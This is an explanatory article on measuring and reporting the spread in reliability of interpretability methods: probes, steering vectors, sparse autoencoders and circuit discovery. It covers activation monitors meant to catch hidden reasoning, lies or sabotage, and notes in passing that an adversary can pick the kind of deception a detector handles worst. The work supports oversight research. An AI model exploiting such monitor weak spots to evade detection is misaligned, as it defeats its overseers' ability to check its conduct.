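# How Much the Reliability of Interpretability Methods Varies, and How to Report It

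## Why an average can hide the failures that matter

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks. A large language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers use interpretability methods to read the activations, change them, or identify which parts of the network produced an answer. The model they study is called the target model.

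Interest in interpretability methods comes partly from doubts about how much a model's text reveals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes research plans at the AI company Anthropic, which found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads activations might detect what a reader of the text would miss, provided the monitor is reliable, meaning that it does its stated job well under given conditions. The usual evidence for reliability is an average score. How well that average predicts reliability in a particular use depends on the spread, which is how much reliability varies between inputs, tasks, models or analysis settings.

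### The methods, and what counts as success

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request or a lie. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest design. The probe multiplies each token's activation vector x by a learned weight vector w, and averages over the n tokens of the text:

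score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The operator picks a threshold, and the probe flags any text that scores above it. The probe adds very little computation because the target model has to compute its activations anyway. Google uses more elaborate probes to guard against misuse of its Gemini models. A probe succeeds when it sorts cases correctly.

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations while it runs, to shift its behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced an activation h with h + α‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ is the direction and α sets the strength. Their Δ was meant to make Claude Opus 4.6 finish a rhyming couplet with "mouse" instead of "rabbit". The behaviour changed as intended roughly half the time, on a single prompt.

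Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a few active features, drawn from a list longer than the vector. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the list to a dictionary of concepts. One measure of an SAE's success is how closely the active features rebuild the original activation, and another is whether each feature has a single meaning that someone can put into words. To test for such meanings at scale, researchers have one language model describe a feature and a second model use the description to predict where the feature will be active.

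Circuit discovery looks for the parts of a model that carry out a task. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) describes the aim as finding sparse subgraphs, called circuits, that correspond to specific behaviours. The usual measure of success is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces when the experimenter disables everything else. If the full model scores the right answer 4 units above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scores it 3 units above, faithfulness is 75%.

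The newest tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about activations placed in its prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they train it on questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden system prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests the oracle on harder cases, such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it. A wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the activation lacks the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words.

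Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, in which one model writes a description of an activation and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic explains in its plain-language account that the models are trained this way because nobody independently knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. The score is the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8, but the descriptions still made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as the score rose. Claims about a text's theme were more accurate than claims about its details, so a single score doesn't show that the descriptions are less reliable for a user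 who wants a name or a quotation than for one who wants the theme.

### Two ways to score a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it suits researchers who want to know whether the information is there at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC for that purpose, but acknowledges that lie detectors in real use need strict limits on false alarms.

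Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to what an operator experiences. The operator sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of negative cases raise an alarm, and recall is the share of positive cases that raise one. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that this measure can matter more than AUROC in high-stakes uses where monitoring is costly.

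Two lie detectors can have the same AUROC but catch very different shares of lies at a low false positive rate. One detector might rank half of all lies above every honest answer and score the other half no differently from honest answers. Its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and it would catch about half the lies at a 1% false positive rate. Another detector's scores for lies and honest answers could follow two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for lies shifted upward by 0.95 standard deviations. Its AUROC would also be 0.75, but it would catch only about 8.5% of lies at the same false positive rate.

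Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured a similar gap on real models. Their probe for harmful prompts on the base version of Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.917, yet caught only 39.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. They then kept the probe and its threshold but swapped in the instruction-tuned version of the model. AUROC barely changed, falling to 0.911, but the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also doubled, to 79.1%, because the swap had moved more prompts of both kinds, harmful and harmless, past the old threshold.

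Reports should also state what each recall figure measures. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for their company's model that caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. They set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces. A trace is the full record of an agent's work and contains many passages, so the 93.1% is a share of passages while the 5% is a share of traces. The result would not be comparable with that of a probe limited to flagging 5% of benign passages.

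### Two methods with the same average

Suppose we test two detectors on ten tasks, each involving a different kind of deception. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.85 on every task. Detector B scores 0.95 on eight tasks and 0.45 on the other two. Both average 0.85, since (8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.45) / 10 = 0.85, but B does worse than chance on two of the tasks.

Some users can ignore these failures. A researcher who runs the detector equally over all ten tasks, looking for transcripts worth reading, will find fewer leads on two tasks but more on the other eight. If the researcher reads every flagged transcript, a bad ranking wastes some time but does little other harm. A user whose work falls entirely within one of the eight tasks where B does well should prefer B. Anyone who knows in advance where B fails can use A on those two tasks and B on the other eight, for an average of 0.93, which is higher than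 either method achieves alone.

The difference matters a great deal to a developer whose monitor has to cover all ten kinds of deception, particularly if someone is trying to evade it. An attacker who can choose the kind of deception will choose one of the two that B detects poorly, where B scores 0.45 and A still scores 0.85.

The difference between A and B also matters to users whose mix of cases differs from the benchmark's. An average over ten tasks gives each a weight of one tenth, but few deployments have such an even mix. If 60% of real cases come from the two weak tasks, B's weighted average falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.65, while A's does not change. If a user needs the detector on three of the ten tasks and does not know which ones are weak, the chance that B works on all three is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%.

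*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes for Gemma-2-9B-IT on ten deception datasets. The single probe with the highest mean AUROC reached 0.721. Probes built with prompts that matched a particular kind of deception improved AUROC by almost nothing on some datasets and by more than 86% on another. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a score that rose by 86% must have started below 0.54, which is close to guessing.

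### The levels at which reliability can vary

Tasks are one level among several. The table lists the six that come up most often in evaluations of these methods.

| Level | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The individual prompt or answer | The task, the model and the method |
| Sample of data | Which examples the researcher happened to draw | The source of the examples |
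| Wording | The phrasing of a prompt or description | Its meaning |
| Task | The behaviour or kind of lie under study | The target model |
| Target model | The model, or its version | The task |
| Analyst's settings | Layer, threshold, random seed, scoring model | The target model and the data |

There is evidence that reliability varies with the input, the target model and the analyst's settings. Lee and colleagues point to earlier work in which steering failed or had unintended effects on particular examples, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Shire and Kim saw both false alarms and missed cases across target models. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level, but recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites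 findings that circuits change with the analyst's minor experimental choices.

A method that is steady at one level is not necessarily steady at the others. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this. The study scored descriptions of a couple of hundred SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. In one test, called simulation, a language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

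The intraclass correlation measures whether features keep their scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means a feature with a good score will get a good score again, while a value near 0 means the good score was luck. With reworded descriptions, the intraclass correlation for simulation was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. With the same procedure but a fresh set of example texts, it was −0.02 and −0.05, which is effectively zero.

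A researcher who had tested only the wording would have called these scores dependable, because every reworded description was tested on the same examples, and the scores varied mainly with the examples. Reliability at one level does not establish reliability at another. An experiment that holds something fixed cannot measure the effect of changing it, and new phrasing, new evidence and a new network affect a method in different ways.

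Drawing new examples also changed which features ranked best. Overlap between two sets can be measured with the Jaccard index, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union, so two lists of ten features with five in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. On Apertus, the ten best features before and after rewording overlapped about 44 times more than expected by chance. After a fresh draw of examples, the overlap was near chance or below it. Anyone who selects the "most interpretable" features for later work could therefore get a very different set from a new sample of examples.

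An average can also stay stable while the individual scores behind it change. van der Ben and colleagues ran a second test, detection, in which the language model sorts passages into those that activate a feature and those that do not. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.15. Some of this variation may be genuine, since a feature that responds to computer code can be expected to score differently on Wikipedia. Heterogeneity is the part of the spread that reflects real differences and would remain with unlimited data. Separating it from noise requires statistical models of variation.

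Sometimes a method's accuracy varies little. *Pando* (2026) tested nine ways of investigating a model on decision problems about cars, films and policies, and each one's accuracy varied by less than five percentage points across the three topics. This is good evidence that the surface framing of the problem matters little, but it doesn't show how accurate the methods would be on a different target model.

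A method that is stable at every level can still be wrong, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) use "stability" to mean how sensitive an interpretation is to small random changes, and "reliability" to mean how well it agrees with the truth. They treat stability as a precondition for reliability, because the true interpretation is rarely available for comparison. In their experiments on tabular data, the accuracy of a model's predictions was not associated with the stability of the interpretations.

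### The order of work

These scores matter largely because people use them in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model can safely work on the company's servers because a probe would catch attempted sabotage. That argument depends on how well the probe performs on that model and that kind of sabotage, which an average over other models and tasks may not reveal.

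Someone assessing a method for such a purpose, or for a humbler one, can work in this order:

1. State the claim. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, so that some test could prove them wrong. "This probe detects deception" is too vague to fail. "This probe catches 90% of lies about completed work, in this model, at a 1% false positive rate" can fail.
2. Choose the levels. These are the ones at which the real use will differ from the test. If the developer updates the model every month, the target model has to be among them.
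3. Measure, moving one level at a time where the budget allows. Keep the score for every cell, meaning every combination of method, task and target model.
4. Separate noise from heterogeneity. With twenty lies and twenty honest answers, an AUROC of 0.45 could easily have come out at 0.55.
5. Report the spread next to the average, along with the settings. For SAE descriptions, van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum: the text collection, how the researcher selected examples, the number of independent draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability.
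6. Predict where the method will fail next, write the prediction down, and test it on new cases.
7. Argue from the results to the decision, and say what will protect the system in the cells where the method does not work.

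## Measuring spread across inputs: steering vectors

Spread across inputs is convenient to measure first for steering vectors, because the experimenter knows which way the behaviour should move and can score each input by running it with and without the vector. Early papers mostly reported the average of these scores. Plotting the individual scores shows that a vector with a good average can move the behaviour the wrong way on many inputs.

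### Building the vector

Most of the evidence concerns one recipe, contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses questions with two possible answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that does not. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for short-sightedness. The question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now, which makes B the target answer. The experimenter then:

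1. appends the target answer to the question, runs the model, and records the activation at one layer, at the token for the answer's letter;
2. does the same with the other answer;
3. subtracts the second activation from the first, so that much of what the two runs share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out;
4. repeats this for every training question and averages the differences.

Write xᵢ for a training question, yᵢ⁺ for its target answer, yᵢ⁻ for the opposite answer, and a(x, y) for the activation at the chosen layer. With N training questions, the steering vector is

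v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

To steer, the experimenter adds λv to the activations at that layer while the model answers a new question. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ should suppress the behaviour.

If B were the target answer in every training question, the vector would contain the difference between the letters B and A as well as any difference between short-sighted and patient answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter stood for the target answer, so that the difference between the letters would cancel in the average.

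### Scoring a single input

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a two-answer question, the natural measure of the behaviour is the gap between two logits:

m(λ) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Tan and colleagues measured this gap at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the steerability:

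s = Σₖ (λₖ − λ̄)(mₖ − m̄) / Σₖ (λₖ − λ̄)²

Here λ̄ and m̄ are the averages over the seven strengths. The strengths are symmetric around zero, so λ̄ is 0. The denominator is then 7, and the formula reduces to s = Σₖ λₖmₖ / 7. The table applies it to three made-up inputs.

| Strength λ | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | −3.0 | −2.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
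| Input 2 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Input 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

For the third input, the sum is −3.6 − 2.1 − 0.9 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = −4.2, so the slope is −4.2 / 7 = −0.6. Because the slope is negative, the input is anti-steerable, meaning the vector moves the model away from the target answer.

The three slopes average 0.8, which looks good. Averaging the three rows first and then fitting a single line also gives 0.8, because when every input is tested at the same strengths, the slope of the averaged row equals the mean of the three slopes. A steerability score for a whole dataset is therefore always a mean, and readers can't tell from it whether steering had the opposite of its intended effect on one input in three.

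An input with a negative slope can still favor the target answer. At strength 1, the third input's gap falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Counting only the two options, the probability of the target answer drops from 82% to 71%, so it is still the more likely one. For the second input, that probability rises from 27% to 50%, which makes the two options equally likely. Someone who only cares which answer the model gives would prefer the third input's result at this strength, even though the vector made it worse.

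Braun uses a simpler score, the gap at strength 1 minus the gap with no steering, and counts an input as anti-steerable if the result is negative. The two definitions can disagree. Suppose an input's gaps at the seven strengths are −3, −2, −1, 0, 0.5, −0.2 and 0. Its slope is about 1.0, so it is steerable by the first definition, but its score is −0.2, so it is anti-steerable by Braun's. Subtracting the vector suppresses the behaviour as intended, but adding it at strength 1 does not increase the behaviour. Anyone who reports a share of anti-steerable inputs should state which definition they used.

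### How much steerability varies

Tan and colleagues built vectors for 40 datasets, most of which contained 1,000 model-written questions about a single trait, such as a political view, a personality type or a wish to avoid being shut down. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test. They steered two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

In every dataset, steerability varied widely and was negative for some inputs. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Datasets with a high median tended to have a single peak, while those with a low median more often had two, one on either side of the median. Sometimes one of these peaks was below zero. The dataset on short-sighted rewards had two peaks.

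Sampling noise cannot explain the differences in slope between inputs, because the logits for a fixed prompt barely change from one run to the next. Each slope is a property of the input as worded, and a rephrased question might have a different slope. A badly chosen layer is also an unlikely cause. Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search for the worst datasets and found the same best layer for almost all of them.

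Some of the spread came from the answer format. On some datasets the vector worked much better when the target answer was B, and on others when it was A. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was generally easier. These biases accounted for much of the spread in some datasets and very little in others.

These biases appeared even though the training data contained equal numbers of each arrangement. Balancing the data makes the letters cancel in the average that forms the vector, but later layers may still respond to the vector differently when the target is A than when it is B. The usual correction for a model that favours one letter doesn't help either, because it shifts the model's starting preference and the bias here is in how far that preference moves.

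### Whether the dataset or the model is responsible

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They ranked the datasets by average steerability on each model and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.769, but it fell to 0.586 when the test prompts included instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. Steerability was also highly correlated between these two models and two others, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the four differ considerably in size and training.

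This is good evidence about averages, but the evidence about spread is weaker. The variance of steerability within a dataset had a correlation of only 0.465 between Llama and Qwen, and many datasets were far more variable on one model than on the other. A rank correlation also ignores the overall level, so it would be 1 even if every dataset were half as steerable on Qwen as on Llama. A developer can reasonably use published results on one model to guess which behaviours will be hard to steer on another, but will have to measure the share of anti-steerable inputs on the second model.

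"A property of the dataset" also covers several possible causes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the questions might be too few or too poor, the model might not represent the behaviour along a single direction, or what people call one behaviour might be several inside the model.

### Changing the training prompt

To test whether poor training examples were to blame, Braun varied the training prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of the same datasets, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Each prompt used one or more of three ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gives seven combinations, including the standard recipe, which uses only the filled-in answer.

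All seven prompt types moved the average in the right direction, and none was clearly best. But about a third of inputs overall were anti-steerable, meaning they moved in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 29% to 43% depending on the prompt type, and it varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. For the six most steerable datasets, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5% across the prompt types. For the six least steerable, it was around half, and some prompt types gave a negative average.

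Vectors for the same behaviour were quite different, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Even so, datasets that did well with one prompt type usually did well with the others, often with a correlation above 0.8.

The results for individual inputs matched far less well. Results from the prompt with only five examples correlated negatively with those from many of the other prompt types, so the inputs its vector steered best tended to be ones that those prompts' vectors steered badly. A new training prompt seems to shift failures to other inputs more than it reduces them. A list of anti-steerable inputs made with one vector is therefore a poor guide to which inputs will fail with another, even when both vectors target the same behaviour.

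More training data would probably not have helped, because with 200 or more examples, redrawing the training set gave almost the same vector each time (cosine similarity above 0.99). Braun acknowledges that the comparison of prompt types may have favoured vectors trained on the standard format, since the test questions always used that format. This could hide a modest advantage for one of the alternatives, but probably not one large enough to solve the problem. Braun attributes the problem to how the model represents each behaviour, and found that geometric properties of the training activations help predict it.

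*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a related workshop paper, points out the largest gap in this evidence, which is that all of it comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions.

### Free text

People mostly want to steer what a model writes, and written answers are harder to score because there is no single answer token whose logit the experimenter can read. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes building a vector from activations taken just before the response begins, at its last token, or averaged over the whole response. A language model then judges how strongly each steered response shows the behaviour.

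In *AxBench*, the best-known benchmark of this kind, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0.

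Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. A difference-in-means vector, a close relative of contrastive activation addition, scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. These are means over concepts, so they give little direct information about spread. However, a response with no zero rating scores at least 1, so the difference-in-means average of 0.239 means that at most 24% of its responses scored above zero. At least 76% got a zero on at least one of the three ratings, even though Wu and colleagues had chosen the best steering strength for each concept on a separate set of instructions.

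Those failures are not anti-steerable inputs. An unsteered model will hardly ever mention the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for a recipe, so the concept rating starts at 0 and cannot fall. AxBench can show that a vector did nothing or ruined the text, but for concepts like this it cannot show that a vector pushed the output away from the concept. Detecting that in free text requires a behaviour the model already shows some of the time, such as flattery or refusal.

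Later work has changed the ranking of methods more than it has filled this gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name SAE features, and set a separate strength for each one. This brought SAE steering close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but it still did worse than prompting. They plot the score for each concept as well as the mean, whereas AxBench's headline tables do not show individual scores. They also found several cases in which the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to text about the right topic or a neighbouring one. Such errors make a vector look less reliable than it is and add to the apparent spread.

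Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. No activation steering method was more effective than prompting without also causing more side effects. Their benchmark also measures sample sensitivity, which is how much a method's improvement changes when the experimenter builds the vector from a different training set of the same size. This describes spread across training sets, so a method could score well on it while failing on the same third of test inputs every time.

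### Newer models

Differences between behaviours persist on newer models. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in judged text on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Before studying side effects, it checked whether steering significantly moved each behaviour's own score in the expected direction. On each Gemma model 52 behaviours passed and 22% failed, while on Qwen 47 passed and 30% failed. These failure rates are not comparable with the share of anti-steerable inputs, because a behaviour could also fail if the vector had no effect.

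In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours on 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. He chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on new questions. The average gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, so a behaviour's average effect in multiple choice is highly repeatable. The effects carried over unevenly to free text, which he tested for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. This unevenness affects how to read the older results from Tan and colleagues, who relied on multiple choice partly because earlier work had found that it generally agreed with free text.

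*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines individual prompts and sorts those on which steering failed to produce the target token into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the kind of task, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering direction. Another 10% to 35% of failures looked just like successes, except that the target token ranked second to fifth. A pass-or-fail score treats these near misses the same as prompts on which the vector had no effect.

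Side effects also vary between models. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering one safety-related behaviour changed social behaviours such as sycophancy by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B but only about 5% on the other models.

The pattern Tan and colleagues found therefore holds in part. Some behaviours are still much easier to steer than others, on newer models and in free text. It is far less certain that steering still pushes the model the wrong way on a third of inputs, because that figure comes from a 2023 model choosing between two answers. The share could be lower in free text, which has no answer letters and so lacks one known source of the spread. It could also be higher, because the vector has to keep working over a whole response. The largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion parameters, and they offer no direct evidence about frontier models.

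### What to plot

The most useful plot is a histogram of steerability for each dataset, with one value per input, a line at zero, and a label giving the share of inputs below it. Placing the histograms side by side in order of their medians shows which behaviours can be steered reliably and which only have a good average. If the vector will be used at one fixed strength, it helps to plot the change at that strength too, since the slope can miss an effect that rises and then falls as strength increases.

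A single wide peak centred near zero suggests the vector has no consistent effect on the behaviour. In that case, trying another method is probably better than continuing to adjust the strength.

Two peaks in the histogram suggest that the vector's effect is fairly consistent within each of two groups of inputs but differs between them. The first thing to check is whether the groups match the answer format, which can be done by colouring the histogram by the letter or word that stands for the target answer. For example, suppose the slopes average 1.5 when the target is B and −0.5 when it is A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, and that the groups are equally large. The overall mean is still positive, at 0.5, but about 42% of inputs are anti-steerable, and nearly all of them have A as the target. The variance is 1.0 between the groups and 0.25 within them, so the letter explains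 1.0 / 1.25, or 80%, of the total variance. Such a result mostly reflects the test format and would be a poor basis for predicting how the vector behaves in free text.

If the letters don't separate the peaks, reading about twenty inputs from each peak may show whether the dataset combines two behaviours that the model treats separately. A set of questions on self-preservation, for example, might mix questions about being shut down with questions about having one's goals changed. A separate vector for each group may then work, if there is a way to tell which group a new input belongs to. The split needs testing on fresh inputs, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing a dataset will eventually find one that seems to explain the peaks.

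In free text, two peaks can also appear because the experimenter generated only one response per input. The rhyming experiment that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on a single prompt. If every input had that success rate, one response per input would make about half of the inputs look like complete successes and the rest like complete failures. With ten responses per input, the measured success rates would instead cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Generating several responses per input, both with and without the vector, and plotting the change in the average rating reduces this problem. Behaviour, relevance and fluency ratings are best plotted separately, because a combined score of zero does not show whether the vector failed to change the behaviour or broke the text.

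## Measuring spread across samples, wording and settings: circuit discovery

Circuit discovery combines many inputs into one map of the parts of the model that carry out a task, whereas a steering vector can be scored on each input separately. Researchers usually publish one map per task. To measure the spread, they have to repeat the whole procedure with new data, wording or settings and compare the maps. The maps often differ a great deal, although some of the differences matter less than one would expect from the numbers.

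### From patched activations to a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a model as a set of components joined by edges. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. An edge carries the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in most of this research, has 32,491 edges.

A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". The experimenter pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one, in which a third name replaces the second "Tom", so that the text no longer favours Anna over Tom. The search then has four steps:

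1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but replace what one edge carries with its value from the corrupted run. Researchers call this activation patching. The change in the output is the edge's score for that input.
3. Do the same for every edge and every input, and average each edge's scores over the inputs.
4. Keep the edges whose average scores are furthest from zero.

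Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score from the second step as

S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, and Mₑ is what edge e carries. Y measures the behaviour, for example as the gap between the logits for "Anna" and "Tom". The exact calculation takes two runs of GPT-2 small per edge per input, so 1,000 inputs would need about 65 million runs.

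Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces most of those runs with an estimate. It multiplies the difference between an edge's two activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give a score for every edge.

EAP's estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat up to 3. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Here the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the activation difference of 3 gives 1, the correct size of the effect.

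To test a circuit, the experimenter runs the clean prompt through it while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. With m for the measure of behaviour, the usual score is

faithfulness = [m_circuit(clean) − m(corrupted)] / [m_full(clean) − m(corrupted)]

If the gap between the two names is −1 on the corrupted prompt, 4 in the full model on the clean prompt and 3 in the circuit, faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 80%. The simpler formula, which gives 3 / 4 = 75% here, is correct only when the gap on the corrupted prompt is zero. Some papers report unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, where 0 is best.

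In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that this score was highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of how experimenters disable edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) recounts their conclusion that the score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. They also found that a circuit with good average faithfulness could score very badly on individual inputs. Later work has found that the circuits themselves are also sensitive to details of method, and has offered a fairly reassuring explanation for the poor scores on individual inputs.

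### Redrawing the data

Méloux and colleagues first calculated exact edge effects in GPT-2 small for IOI and for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a date range with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically about half the mean effect. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over inputs reduces this variation, but the last step of the search, which applies a cutoff to the scores, can magnify what remains. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs equals its mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An edge whose true score is within about 10% of the cutoff can then easily land on the wrong side of it, which changes the circuit.

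To see how much circuits change in practice, Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets by bootstrapping (drawing inputs from the original dataset with replacement). They ran EAP-IG on each one and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. In a third task, subject-verb agreement (SVA), the model chooses a verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

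| Task | Target model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
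| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

An index of 0.56 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges, and 0.80 means they share about 89%. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on SVA is not very informative, because that circuit usually had only one edge. Without it, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. The paraphrase average also excludes SVA, and on the five combinations that both tests cover, the bootstrap average is only 0.43.

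Méloux and colleagues conclude that a circuit depends heavily on the particular sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. The second conclusion is less well supported. A new dataset of the same size should carry about as much sampling noise as a bootstrap resample, yet new datasets gave much more similar circuits. On IOI, the bootstrapped circuits for the two Llama models also gave a different answer from the full model on 66% and 69% of inputs, compared with 15% and 22% for the circuits from new datasets. Some of the low overlap between bootstrapped circuits may therefore come from searches that failed to find a working circuit.

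They suggest, as a tentative minimum, calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only the one-edge circuit in the table would pass. The threshold is stricter for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit gives an index of 6/8, or 0.75, which fails, while replacing one edge in a 100-edge circuit gives 0.98. Anyone who applies the threshold should report the circuit's size next to the index.

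### Changing the settings

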